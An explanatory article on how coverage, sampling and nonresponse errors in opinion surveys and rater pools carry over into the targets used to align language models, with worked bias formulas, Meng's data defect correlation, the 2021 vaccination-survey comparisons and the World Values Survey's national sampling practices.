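# How survey sampling and nonresponse errors become errors in AI value alignment targets

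## How does a survey become a target for an AI system?

Value alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make a system's behaviour fit human values. To align a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, developers and researchers first have to find out what those values are and put them in a form that a training program can use. They mostly do this by asking people. They reuse answers from existing opinion surveys, pay raters to choose between a model's replies, or invite members of the public to propose rules and vote on them.

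However developers ask, a small number of people represent a much larger one. Survey researchers have studied for decades how this can go wrong. They use the term total survey error for all the ways a survey estimate can differ from the true value, from the choice of people to the recording of their answers. If the people who answer a developer's questions differ from the people the model should suit, the developer trains the model toward the wrong values. The developer can't detect this from the training run, because the software runs just as smoothly on skewed answers as on sound ones.

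The developer uses the survey answers to build an alignment target. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) define an alignment target as a data structure that can be turned into an objective function, the quantity that training raises or lowers. A slightly broader definition is more useful for tracing survey errors. In this sense, the target is the distribution of answers, the preference ranking or the written rule that developers train a model to match or judge it against. The target population is the people whose values the target should describe.

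### Four routes from answers to targets

The shortest route is to train a model on survey records. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, collected 3,362 questions from two American survey programmes, Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and the General Social Survey. One question concerns the chances that a woman will lose a job or promotion to a man who is no better qualified. Respondents could pick one of four options, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and the data also record refusals. The model receives the question along with a description of a group, such as people living in the South, and assigns a probability to each option. Training then reduces this quantity:

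loss = average, over questions and groups, of D(survey shares ‖ model probabilities)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. By this standard, the best possible model reproduces the survey's percentages exactly, even where they are wrong. The method cut the distance between model and human answers by 32 to 46% compared with the best earlier methods, and the gains held for questions and groups that were not in the training data.

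To compare countries, researchers usually use the World Values Survey (WVS), a set of national surveys of values repeated in waves since 1981. It appeals to them in large part because its answer options are fixed. As *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the distribution of human answers to any question can be computed and compared directly with a model's. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained models on 100,000 WVS records from 12 countries, each pairing a short description of one respondent with an answer that person gave. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) used 80 respondents per country and 31 questions, and called the survey "globally representative", though its gaps in coverage make that hard to accept without qualification.

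Survey shares can also serve as rewards. For some comparison models in *ACE-Align* (2026), the reward for an answer equals the share of respondents who chose it, so an answer chosen by 60% gets a reward of 0.6. A second training signal in the same work compares the options in pairs and treats the more common answer in each pair as preferred. A 51 to 49 split then becomes a plain preference, which a survey error of two percentage points could reverse.

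Most chatbots are shaped more by a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see a prompt with two or more candidate replies and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and score any reply, and the developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score well. The alignment target here is a preference ranking. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticize research for concentrating on the reward model and the training algorithm while assuming that the choices reflect what people truly prefer. They re-examined a widely used set of ratings published by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, and found choices that look like clear mistakes. In one, a user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for "any others". The rater preferred a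 reply that kept discussing board games to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. Yeh and colleagues count this as an error, though "any others" could mean other board games, in which case the rater read the request correctly. Either way, the reward model is trained on the choice with no record of this ambiguity.

Asking people only to choose between two replies also fails to record the conditions they attach to their preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found many such conditions. People reject some behaviour by default but accept it on request, and they accept other behaviour only when it suits the user's age.

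The third route turns public input into written rules. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, a language model compares replies using a short list of principles, and its comparisons replace many of those made by people. The collective version takes its principles from the public. Participants submit statements on an online platform called Polis and vote on one another's, and the platform highlights statements that win support across groups with different opinions. OpenAI has also consulted the public about the rules for its models. Statements from the collective process can be very vague. Klingefjord and colleagues cite "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice", and ask whether two people who vote for the same statement hold the same value.

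In their own alternative, a chatbot interviews participants about what matters to them in a particular situation, and participants then judge which of two values is the wiser guide to it. They tried it on 500 Americans with three deliberately divisive prompts, one of them about abortion, and 89% of participants thought the outcome was fair. That is a good sign for the procedure, but it cannot show whether people who didn't take part would agree.

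Finally, researchers score finished models against survey results. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models, and measured how far each answer was from the human distribution in the matching country. They take no position on whether a closer match is always desirable. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compare models with WVS answers from 66 countries and regions, and hypothesise that the average human distribution is the ideal goal for a model. These scores don't change a model directly, but they affect which model counts as better aligned, and a developer may well train toward them.

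Researchers turn survey answers into targets in different ways. Wedgwood and colleagues weight the answers, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the population, and leave out people who gave no substantive answer. Liu and colleagues use unweighted counts, dividing the number of people who chose an option by the number who chose any option. In the example from Suh and colleagues, refusal is one of the answers the model must learn to predict. Each method is defensible for some purpose, but the three would produce different targets from the same interviews. Unweighted counting is probably the most common. A literature search in *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026) found that most machine learning studies using survey data ignore both the weights and the sampling design.

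### One question on its way through a survey

Suppose a developer wants a model to reflect what a country's adults think about women's chances at work, and commissions a survey with the question about promotions. The target population is every adult in the country. The survey organisation cannot interview them all, so it selects people using a list or procedure called a sampling frame. The frame might consist of telephone numbers, postal addresses, or the members of an online panel. Adults missing from the frame cannot be selected, which causes coverage error. *Total Survey Error (TSE) and Total Survey Quality (TSQ)*, a set of university lecture slides by Ripberger, gives the example of a telephone survey that misses households with only mobile phones. A frame can also include people outside the target population.

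The organisation draws a sample of, say, 1,000 people from the frame. A different sample would have given a slightly different result, and this chance variation is called sampling error. Some of the selected people never answer the phone and others decline to take part, which survey researchers call unit nonresponse. The error this causes depends on who is missing. If women who have lost a promotion are more eager than others to talk about the subject, the survey will overestimate the share of people who think such losses are very likely.

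Some people who take part will skip this question, refuse to answer it or say "don't know", which is called item nonresponse. Others give an answer that differs from what they think, perhaps because a man speaking to a female interviewer wants to sound sympathetic, or because someone misunderstood the wording. The gap between the recorded answer and the person's actual view is measurement error. Later, a clerk may make a clerical error, such as typing 5 instead of 50, and analysts may introduce adjustment error by weighting the answers with an out-of-date census.

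One more error would remain even if every adult in the country answered fully and honestly. The question measures beliefs about how often women lose out, but the developer may want to know, for instance, how a chatbot should advise a woman who suspects discrimination. Survey researchers call this gap between what a question measures and what the user of the data wants to know specification error. It is a particular concern in AI work because the WVS and the General Social Survey began long before anyone could have written their questions with chatbots in mind.

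These errors fall into two groups. Coverage error, sampling error and unit nonresponse are errors of representation, which concern who answers. Measurement error and specification error concern what the recorded answers mean, and survey researchers group them under measurement. Item nonresponse has features of both, since the person takes part in the survey but does not answer a particular question. The division is useful because the two groups need different remedies. Recruiting a broader set of people will not fix a badly chosen question, and careful wording does not help include people who were never asked.

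### Bias, variance and the size of the sample

Every one of these errors can do two kinds of harm to an estimate. It can push the estimate in a constant direction, so that repeating the survey would give the same mistake on average, and statisticians call this bias. Or it can make the estimate jump about from one repetition to the next, which is variance. The usual summary of the two is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. Writing θ for the true value and θ̂ for the estimate:

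MSE(θ̂) = average of (θ̂ − θ)² = bias² + variance

An election can illustrate sampling error because the true result is known afterwards. Ripberger uses the 2024 presidential vote in Cleveland County, Oklahoma, where Donald Trump won 56.35% of 119,294 ballots. Three random samples of 500 ballots put his share at 58.0%, 54.8% and 55.8%. The standard error, which is the typical size of such misses, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the estimated share and n is the number of people sampled. For the third sample it is 2.2 percentage points, which gives the usual margin of error of about 4.3 points either way. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, a sample 100 times larger has a standard error one tenth the size.

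Now suppose the sample came from a panel that over-represented Trump's voters, so that the estimate ran 5 points too high on average. With 500 people, the squared bias is 25 and the variance is a little under 5, and the square root of their sum gives a typical error of about 5.5 points. With 50,000 people from the same panel, the variance is close to zero, but the typical error is still 5.0 points. The larger survey would also be more misleading, because its margin of error would shrink to about 0.4 points around a figure that is 5 points off, and the published range would almost certainly exclude the true value.

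The margin of error covers only variance, because analysts can calculate it from the sample itself. They can usually detect bias only by comparing the survey's estimate with a known true value, such as an election result. Nobody counts the whole population's views on promotions or on how a chatbot should talk about abortion, so anyone building an alignment target has to find indirect evidence of bias.

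The same problem affects how researchers evaluate models. To estimate how close a perfect model could come to the survey results, Suh and colleagues repeatedly drew respondents from the original survey and measured how far each group's answers were from the full results. On one set of questions, the average distance was 0.031. Their best model reached 0.094, compared with 0.178 for a model that gives every option the same probability. The 0.031 floor is a reasonable allowance for sampling error, but it does not account for coverage or nonresponse error, because any skew shared by all the respondents affects both the groups and the full results and cancels out. Suh and colleagues rely on pollsters to correct for those errors by weighting their samples to resemble the population. A model could therefore reach the floor and still reproduce all the bias that the weights missed.

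### Survey methodology comes to training data

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, made the general case for treating the labelling of training data as a form of survey. A screen on which a rater compares replies looks much like a web questionnaire, and both need answers that capture the person's judgement and people who represent the relevant population. But a survey asks each person many questions and estimates a population figure for each question, while a rater repeats one task so that a model can learn a general pattern. They argued that no single label therefore has to mirror public opinion, but that the labels together should represent the population's views.

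Eckman and colleagues worried mainly about selection bias, which arises when people's willingness to take part is related to the answers they would give. For example, a survey on health insurance that recruits people in doctors' waiting rooms will overstate how many people have insurance, because insured people are more likely to be there. Similarly, if the people who sign up for labelling work are less likely to call a text toxic, a model trained on their labels could also detect less toxicity. Preference ratings seemed especially vulnerable to them because such ratings are matters of opinion. They noted that 22% of the workers who labelled data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were Filipino and another 22% were Bangladeshi. Whether that makes the group unrepresentative depends on whom it ought to represent. In a footnote, they asked whether the population is the people who use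 a model or the people it affects, and left the question for later work.

The target population for labelling was still an open question two years later. Eckman and Kreuter raised it again in May 2026, in a course they taught with Andrew Gordon of Prolific, a company that supplies online research participants and raters. Their slides, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), apply total survey error to raters. Coverage error concerns which people never become raters, sampling concerns which raters to employ, and the rater's effect on the label parallels the interviewer's influence on a respondent. Labelling also involves a second sample, the texts or images that somebody chose to have labelled, which has its own gaps. According to the slides, machine learning researchers typically do nothing about unrepresentative samples. One reason given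 is that projects often collect about three labels per item across thousands of items, and three people cannot represent a population. Another is that expertise matters more than representativeness for specialist tasks.

The analogy is weakest where it touches on truth. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out the problem in two short equations. A survey researcher writes

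recorded answer = the person's true value + error

so that someone who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours on one occasion and four on another. In conventional machine learning, the true value belongs to the thing the rater is looking at:

recorded label = the item's true label + error

They split the second kind of error into the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the rater and passing lapses such as tiredness. This is reasonable when raters judge whether a photograph contains a bicycle, but on a question of values it counts a rater's sincere and settled disagreement with the majority as error. Chew and colleagues therefore extend the model to cases in which each rater has their own true answer, and offer a test of which version suits a given task. A developer who averages the ratings without checking which version fits is assuming that all raters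 share one true answer.

The survey profession has focused on the reverse process, the use of AI in surveys. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) is guidance from a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main American professional body. It is written for people who create surveys and covers AI that drafts questions, conducts interviews, codes answers or stands in for respondents. The task force holds that total survey error remains valid but needs adapting to systems whose behaviour varies between runs and versions. It rates synthetic responses, answers that a model produces in place of a person, as the riskiest of the core tasks it considers, and says that dropping the human respondent entirely is "basically outside the bounds of total survey error". An alignment target made from people's answers is still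 within those bounds, but once a model trained on that target produces the next round of answers, there is no respondent whose true value could be used to measure the error.

The total survey error framework describes errors in an estimate, and it stops at the percentage the analyst publishes. When a developer trains a model on that percentage, the errors may not stay the same size. One rater's mistake may average out across thousands of other ratings, much as sampling error shrinks in a large sample, but nothing offsets a bias that most raters share. Training also adds distortions. For example, the most accurate of Ziaei's models kept only half the spread of the human answers it was meant to reproduce. The central question is which survey errors remain after training and how large they are.

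## How much error do missing people cause?

Coverage error and unit nonresponse both come from missing people, and the same arithmetic applies to both. Let m be the share of the target population that is missing. The true average is then a mixture of two groups:

true average = (1 − m) × respondents' average + m × nonrespondents' average

The analyst has only the respondents' average. Subtracting the true average from it gives the bias:

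bias = m × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average)

If 10% of the population is missing, and those people would have supported a statement 20 points less often than the respondents did, the survey overstates support by 2 points. If 70% is missing but would have answered as the respondents did, there is no bias. An analyst can usually work out m, but the difference in the brackets depends on answers the survey didn't collect.

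Sorting people into two fixed groups is a simplification, since the same person may pick up the phone on a quiet evening and ignore it the next day. Survey statisticians therefore give each person a probability of responding, p, alongside the answer that person would give, y. Over many repetitions of the survey, someone with a p of 0.4 turns up twice as often as someone with a p of 0.2, and so counts twice as much. The respondents' average ends up close to the sum of p × y divided by the sum of p. Taking away the plain average of y leaves

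bias ≈ covariance of p and y ÷ average of p

The covariance is the average of p × y minus the product of the averages of p and y. It is positive when people with high values of y are also more likely to respond, and zero when p and y are unrelated. People outside the frame have a p of zero. Because the formula divides the covariance by the average p, only relative differences in p matter. If everyone becomes half as likely to respond, the covariance and the average p both halve, and the bias stays the same.

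### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A country is 60% rural and 40% urban. If asked, 38% of rural adults and 62% of urban adults would say divorce can be justified.

true support = 0.6 × 38% + 0.4 × 62% = 47.6%

A survey organisation approaches a random sample of adults. In the cities 45% respond, but in the countryside only 20% do, for an overall response rate of 30%. Urban people make up 60% of the respondents.

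survey estimate = 0.6 × 62% + 0.4 × 38% = 52.4%

The estimate is 4.8 points too high by either formula. The missing 70% are mostly rural, and 45.5% of them would have said yes, compared with 52.4% of respondents. The first formula therefore gives 0.7 × (52.4 − 45.5), or about 4.8 points. The second divides the covariance, 0.0144, by the average probability of responding, 0.30, which gives 0.048, or 4.8 points.

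With 1,200 interviews, the standard error is √(0.524 × 0.476 / 1,200), or 1.44 points, and the margin of error is 2.8 points either way. The organisation would publish a range of 49.6% to 55.2%, but the true figure is two points below that range. The survey also reports a minority answer as the majority answer, which matters a lot if a training method keeps only the more common answer.

The mean squared error is 4.8² + 1.44², or about 25.1 squared percentage points. A perfect random sample of n people has no bias, so its mean squared error equals its variance, 2,494/n. The two errors are equal when n is about 99, which is the effective sample size of the 1,200 interviews.

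More interviews of the same kind would barely help, because the squared bias of 23 would remain, and 2,494 divided by 23 is 108. A survey of 1.2 million people with the same skew would be worth 108 random interviews, nine more than the survey of 1,200. Any bias sets a ceiling like this. For a statement that splits the population about evenly, the ceiling is 2,500 divided by the square of the bias in percentage points:

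| Bias (percentage points) | Most that any number of interviews can be worth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 625 |
| 5 | 100 |
| 10 | 25 |
| 20 | 6 |

In very small samples, chance causes more error than missing people do. With 80 respondents per country, as in *Aligned but Flattened*, the standard error in this example would be about 5.6 points, which is larger than the bias. Averaging over many countries or questions would reduce the chance error, but not a bias they all share.

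### Meng's identity

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng rewrote the covariance formula in a form that separates the quality of a dataset from its size. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replaces each person's probability of responding with what actually happened: 1 if the person's answer is in the data and 0 if it isn't. The error of the survey average is then

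error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that answers, σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between whether people answer and what their answers are, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The formula follows from the earlier one, which divides a covariance by f. That covariance equals ρ times two standard deviations. One is σ, and the other is √(f(1 − f)), the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 for a fraction f of people and 0 for the rest. Because the result is algebraic, it holds exactly for every sample, however the organisers found their respondents, provided the recorded answers are true.

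σ measures how hard the question is. For a yes-or-no question it is largest, at 0.5, when the population is evenly split, and it falls to 0.3 when 90% agree. So the same correlation does most damage on divisive questions, which are often the ones a developer most wants to ask.

The correlations involved are very small. If the invented country has 50 million adults, the 1,200 respondents are 0.0024% of them, the middle term is about 204, and the correlation behind the 4.8-point error is just 0.0005. Few researchers would take a correlation that small seriously in other settings, but it is larger than proper random sampling would typically produce. Random sampling keeps ρ to around one divided by the square root of the population size, which here is 0.00014. Pollsters can normally ignore the size of a country because random selection shrinks the correlation just enough to cancel the effect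 of a larger population. When people select themselves, nothing ensures that the correlation shrinks in this way.

Meng's main case was the 2016 US presidential election. Estimates from a large online election survey put the correlation for Donald Trump's voters at about −0.005. Meng then imagined pooling enough polls to cover 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people. With that correlation, the pooled data would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. If 1% of voters respond, a correlation of −0.005 means that the response rate is a tenth of a percentage point lower among Trump's supporters than among everyone else. That relative difference of about 10% is enough to make an even race look like 47.5 to 52.5, with Trump behind.

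This also shows that ρ depends on the size of the survey, not just on the population. If one group stays 10% less likely to respond as the survey grows, ρ rises roughly with the square root of f, so a value measured in one survey can't be used in the formula for another of a very different size without adjustment.

Size does help when a dataset covers most of the population. Meng compares a survey that invites a random 1% of people and gets answers from 60% of them with an administrative file that covers 80% of the population. The file gives the better average unless its correlation is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. If the file covers only half the population, that factor drops to 13. Even covering half the population guarantees little. With a correlation of 0.05, the answers of 115 million Americans would estimate the average no more accurately than 400 random interviews.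 Surveys and rating projects for AI reach a tiny fraction of any national population, so their size doesn't protect them in this way.

Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied the identity to the 60,000 respondents of the 2024 Cooperative Election Study and found the same pattern as in 2016. The study's organisers draw a random set of adults from census data, then find the members of an online panel who most resemble them on traits such as gender and race. Despite the matching, the correlation for Trump's voters was −0.0030 after an adjustment for turnout, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. The 4,222 respondents in Texas gave an estimate only as accurate as 19 random interviews would, and the 88 in Wyoming gave one as accurate as 17 would. These figures include people who did not vote, but restricting the sample to confirmed voters reduced the typical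 error in a state only from 13 points to 12.

Chooi reads the results as support for what Meng calls the law of large populations, under which, at a fixed correlation, the ratio of a survey's error to that of a random sample grows with the square root of the population. A simpler explanation may be that the bias was similar in percentage points in every state. The study interviewed roughly the same fraction of voters in each state, so large states had larger samples. Random sampling error shrinks as samples grow, so the same bias would look worse in large states when measured against it.

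Calculating ρ, like detecting any other bias, takes an outside count of the truth.

### The vaccination surveys

Covid-19 vaccination supplied such a count. In 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published running totals of first doses while several surveys were asking adults whether they had had one. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three online surveys with the CDC's figures from January to May:

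| Survey | How it reached people | Typical number of responses | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Invitations in the news feeds of active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to households drawn at random from the Census Bureau's address file | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | A standing panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

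The smallest survey was by far the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and far from that figure. By April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were less informative than 10 random interviews. The CDC's records also contain errors, but Bradley and colleagues calculate that if the official count were 5% off, the Facebook survey's error in May would still be between 14 and 20 percentage points.

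The sampling frames are part of the reason. The Census Bureau had a mobile number or email address for only about 81% of the households in its file. Ipsos could recruit from any address and lent tablets to panel members without internet access, though these members made up only about 1% of the final sample. The Facebook survey also under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points after weighting, because its weights did not adjust for education. In all three surveys, people without a degree were less likely to report being vaccinated.

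Education cannot be the whole explanation, because the Census survey weighted its answers by education and race and still overestimated uptake by more than 10 points in late May. Either the people it missed differed from its respondents in some other way, or some respondents misreported their vaccination. Bradley and colleagues suspect political partisanship, which is related to both vaccination and willingness to answer surveys.

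The same Facebook survey was less accurate in India. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) found that about 25,000 responses a week gave an average error of 37 points, making them about as accurate as two random interviews. Active Facebook users were 40% of Indian adults, compared with 87% in the United States. After weighting, 75% of the sample was urban, against 31% in the census, and 74% had been to college, against 13%. The sample in the invented country above was less skewed, with 60% urban respondents instead of 40%.

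Yang and colleagues also examined a random telephone survey of about 2,700 Indians a week. Its weighted sample matched the census almost exactly on age, gender, education and urban residence, but its estimates were still off by 14 points on average, making them only as accurate as nine random interviews. A sample can therefore match the population on every trait checked and still be badly wrong on the question of interest.

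Errors of this size also occurred outside Facebook and India. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared 34 German surveys of people aged 18 to 59 with official vaccination records. The median error was 9.8 points. In 29 surveys, the error was larger than chance could plausibly explain, and 24 of these overestimated uptake.

### What a biased survey can still measure

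The operators of the Facebook survey objected to an early draft of the American comparison. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) accepted that their survey overestimated vaccination, but they had designed it to spot local outbreaks and follow trends. For those purposes, a bias does no harm if it is similar everywhere and changes slowly.

They tested this by ranking the states by vaccination rate. On 27 March 2021, when the rates were still low and similar, the survey's ranking agreed poorly with the CDC's, but even a simulated perfect random survey needed nearly 4,000 respondents to do as well. By early May the two rankings agreed closely, and in the summer matching the survey would have taken 15,000 to 20,000 random interviews. The effective sample size of 10 therefore applies to the survey's estimate of the national average, but not to its ranking of the states.

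Their evidence on trends is weaker. Within most states, the survey's estimates rose along with the official figures, with a rank correlation above 0.8. But a rank correlation depends only on order, and the share of people who have ever had a first dose can only go up, so almost any survey whose estimates rose through the spring would have scored well. The survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated how fast vaccination was spreading.

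Reinhart and Tibshirani also point out that the identity attributes every error to ρ, including error from false answers. If some respondents falsely said they were vaccinated, part of the 17-point error is measurement error, and finding the missing people would not remove it. Bradley and colleagues define the correlation to include bias from any source, so the vaccination studies are best read as measurements of total error. Missing people probably account for much of it, given how lopsided the samples were, but nobody has shown exactly how much.

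A developer who trains a model to reproduce survey shares needs those shares to be accurate, and that is where these surveys failed worst. A researcher who only wants to know whether one country is more religious than another can tolerate a bias that both countries share, but the bias may differ between them. The Facebook survey was 17 points too high in the United States in May 2021 and 37 points too high in India on average over the following months, so subtracting one country's figure from the other's would have left an error of about 20 points.

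### When does a low response rate matter?

By the first formula, bias is proportional to the share of people missing only if the difference between respondents and nonrespondents stays the same from one survey to the next. Survey organisations have long treated the response rate as a measure of quality. But in 2008 Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva pooled 59 studies designed to measure nonresponse bias and found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the measured bias, according to a report on survey nonresponse by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The Academies add that a straight-line relationship would have made the problem fairly easy to solve, because an organisation could have reduced the bias by spending more on following up with people who hadn't responded.

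The invented country shows how the relationship breaks down. Only the response rates change from row to row:

| Urban response | Rural response | Overall response | Estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 20% | 30% | 52.4% | 4.8 points |
| 4.5% | 2% | 3% | 52.4% | 4.8 points |
| 90% | 20% | 48% | 56.0% | 8.4 points |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 47.6% | none |

Cutting the overall response rate to a tenth doesn't change the bias, because urban people remain 2.25 times as likely to respond as rural people. The most accurate survey in the table has a response rate of 5%. Raising the original rate to 48% nearly doubles the bias, because all the extra respondents come from the group that was already over-represented. An organisation could easily do this by accident, for instance by emailing more reminders in a country where villages have poor internet access.

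The weak correlation between response rates and bias doesn't mean that nonresponse is usually harmless, because biases could be large at every response rate. The later vaccination studies suggest that how an organisation finds people and lets them answer matters more than the response rate. In von Glasenapp's German data, surveys that selected people at random and combined the web with post or telephone had a typical error of 4 points among people under 60, the smallest of any design. Even with random selection, every survey run only by telephone or only on the web overestimated uptake in that age group. Web surveys of volunteers varied most in accuracy. Some were among the most accurate of all, but nobody could have identified them without the official records.

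A low response rate doesn't bias a result if the reasons people don't respond are unrelated to their answers. Wrong phone numbers and badly timed calls may come close to meeting this condition on many topics, but it has to hold for each question separately. In the invented country, the survey that was 4.8 points wrong about divorce would be right about a statement that 55% of both rural and urban people agree with. If rural people who respond think like rural people who don't, the analyst can remove the divorce error by weighting the two groups to their true sizes. The Census and Indian telephone surveys are reasons not to assume that people who respond think like those in the same group who don't.

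Missing people cause error when their reasons for not taking part are related to their opinions. A survey about trust will tend to miss people who distrust the organisation running it. An online consultation on how chatbots should behave is likely to attract people who use chatbots and have opinions about them, while people who dislike or never use the technology may not hear about the consultation.

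A high response rate still limits how large the error can be. If 95% of people respond and 52.4% of them say yes, true support must lie between 49.8% and 54.8%, however the missing people would have answered. If only 30% respond, the same result means true support could be anywhere from 16% to 86%. Chooi cites a similar calculation by Dominitz and Manski for an election poll with a reported margin of error of about 3 points. Allowing for every possible preference among the people who didn't respond raised the margin to about 49 points. Few analysts would be that pessimistic, but narrowing the range requires some knowledge of who didn't respond and why.

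## Whom do international value surveys miss?

AI researchers who use the World Values Survey often take its coverage for granted. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* gives "nationally representative sampling" as a reason for choosing it, and *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) describes it as representing over 94.5% of the world's population. That figure appears to be the combined population of all the countries that have ever taken part. It includes everyone in China, where only a few thousand adults were interviewed, and people in regions that no interviewer visited.

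### How the WVS draws its samples

The World Values Survey sets common rules, and a team in each country decides how to apply them. According to the official record of wave 7, which ran mainly from 2017 to 2022, the target population was everyone aged 18 or over who had lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their citizenship or language. This leaves out people in prisons and barracks. Some teams narrowed the population further, according to the World Values Survey Association's notes on how each country drew its sample. The Argentine and Serbian teams limited it to citizens (*World Values Survey Wave 7 in Argentina*; *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Serbia*). The Lebanese team meant to represent residents but selected 1,200 citizens (*World Values Survey Wave 7 in Lebanon*), at a time when the country had around a million Syrian refugees.

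Until 2012 the World Values Survey asked each country for at least 1,000 interviews. Since 2017 it has asked for an effective sample size of 1,200, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than 2 million people and 1,500 in very large and diverse ones. This is a stricter rule, because interviewers save on travel by visiting several households in the same place. Neighbours tend to hold similar views, so ten interviews in one village are less informative than one interview in each of ten villages. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of interviews by the design effect:

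design effect ≈ 1 + (b − 1) × r

Here b is the number of interviews in each place and r is the correlation between neighbours' answers. The Philippine team's technical report, Social Weather Stations' *World Values Survey 7* (2020), describes 1,200 interviews, ten in each of 120 villages and urban neighbourhoods. If r were 0.05, the design effect would be 1.45 and the effective sample size about 830. The team's margin of error of about 3 points assumes a simple random sample of 1,200. Officially, only Argentina, Chile and Uruguay planned for less than the required size, but the Philippine survey almost certainly fell short of it too.

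A complete list of people is usually the safest sampling frame. New Zealand's team used the electoral roll, on which the law requires all adult citizens and permanent residents to appear. Other lists have gaps. *World Values Survey 2001*, a catalogue entry from the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), reports that the Chinese team drew its 2001 sample from local household registers and interviewed only people aged 18 to 65 who were registered where they lived. That excluded the millions who had moved from the countryside to the cities without transferring their registration. IHSN records that for wave 6 the team instead used satellite positioning to sample small areas of land, so that it could select migrants too.

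Teams without a usable list often use a random route, in which the interviewer starts at a landmark and calls at houses at a fixed interval, such as every second or every sixth. In the Philippines the landmark could be a village hall, school, church or basketball court, and interviewers tried about 31 addresses per location on average. In rural areas they called at every second household, so 31 calls would take them past about 60 houses, but the average Philippine village or neighbourhood has about 2,400 people. Families on outlying farms therefore had less chance of selection than families near the landmark. The interviewer also decides which building counts as the next house, and a supervisor without a list can't easily tell whether someone skipped a house to avoid a fierce dog.

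The Myanmar team restricted its rural frame much more. According to the World Values Survey's *Wave 7* report on the country, the team drew village tracts (groups of villages) at random, then sent interviewers only to the main village in each. Myanmar has 70,838 villages in 13,240 tracts, so about four in five villages had almost no chance of selection. These villages are presumably smaller than the main ones, so the share of rural people excluded is below four in five, but it could still be large. The team's coverage figure of 91% doesn't reflect this exclusion, because it counts everyone living in the states and regions surveyed.

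Once at the door, the interviewer should choose one adult at random. Interviewers usually do this by listing the adults in the household and using a table called a Kish grid to pick one. This works only if the list is complete. In Lebanon, interviewers listed adults over 21 who were available at the time of the visit, so people who were out at work and anyone aged 18 to 20 had no chance of selection.

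Under quota sampling, interviewers must find a set number of people of each type, such as rural women over 50, and can choose any who are willing. The sample will match the quotas, but the people who agree may differ from others of the same age and sex. In China in 1990, the quotas themselves differed greatly from the population. IHSN's *World Values Survey 1990, Wave 2* (2021) lists them as 70% urban and 60% male, but about three-quarters of people in China lived in the countryside.

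IHSN's *World Values Survey Official Aggregate 1981-2008* (2013) sets out the rules for earlier waves, which allowed quotas only within small areas chosen at random and banned substitutes in surveys that used random selection throughout. Several wave 7 teams used substitutes anyway. In the Philippines, an interviewer who failed to reach the chosen person in two visits continued along the route until ten people had answered. Of the 1,200 interviews, 470 came from the households first selected and 730 from replacements. Substitutes keep the sample at its planned size and in its planned locations, but they are by definition people who were at home and willing to talk, so they are poor stand-ins for those who weren't.

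### From too few villagers to missing regions

Most of these shortcuts over-represent people who are easy to reach. According to the WVS's description of its weights, which IHSN reproduces, early samples from China, India and Nigeria contained too few illiterate and rural people and too many educated and urban ones. Highly educated people were also over-represented in most other countries that needed a correction, though Italy's 1990 sample had too few of them. The WVS tried to correct the imbalance by giving less educated respondents more weight.

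China's later surveys show how much coverage has improved. The figures from 2007 onward come from Pew Research Center's *Appendix C* (2023), part of a study of religion in China:

| Year | Coverage of the Chinese sample |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Quotas of 70% urban and 60% male |
| 2001 | Registered residents aged 18 to 65; six remote provinces, with 5.1% of the population, dropped to save money |
| 2007 | Sampled provinces contained 85% of adults |
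| 2012 | Sampled provinces contained 92% of adults |
| 2018 | Sampled provinces contained 98% of adults; none in Tibet or Xinjiang |

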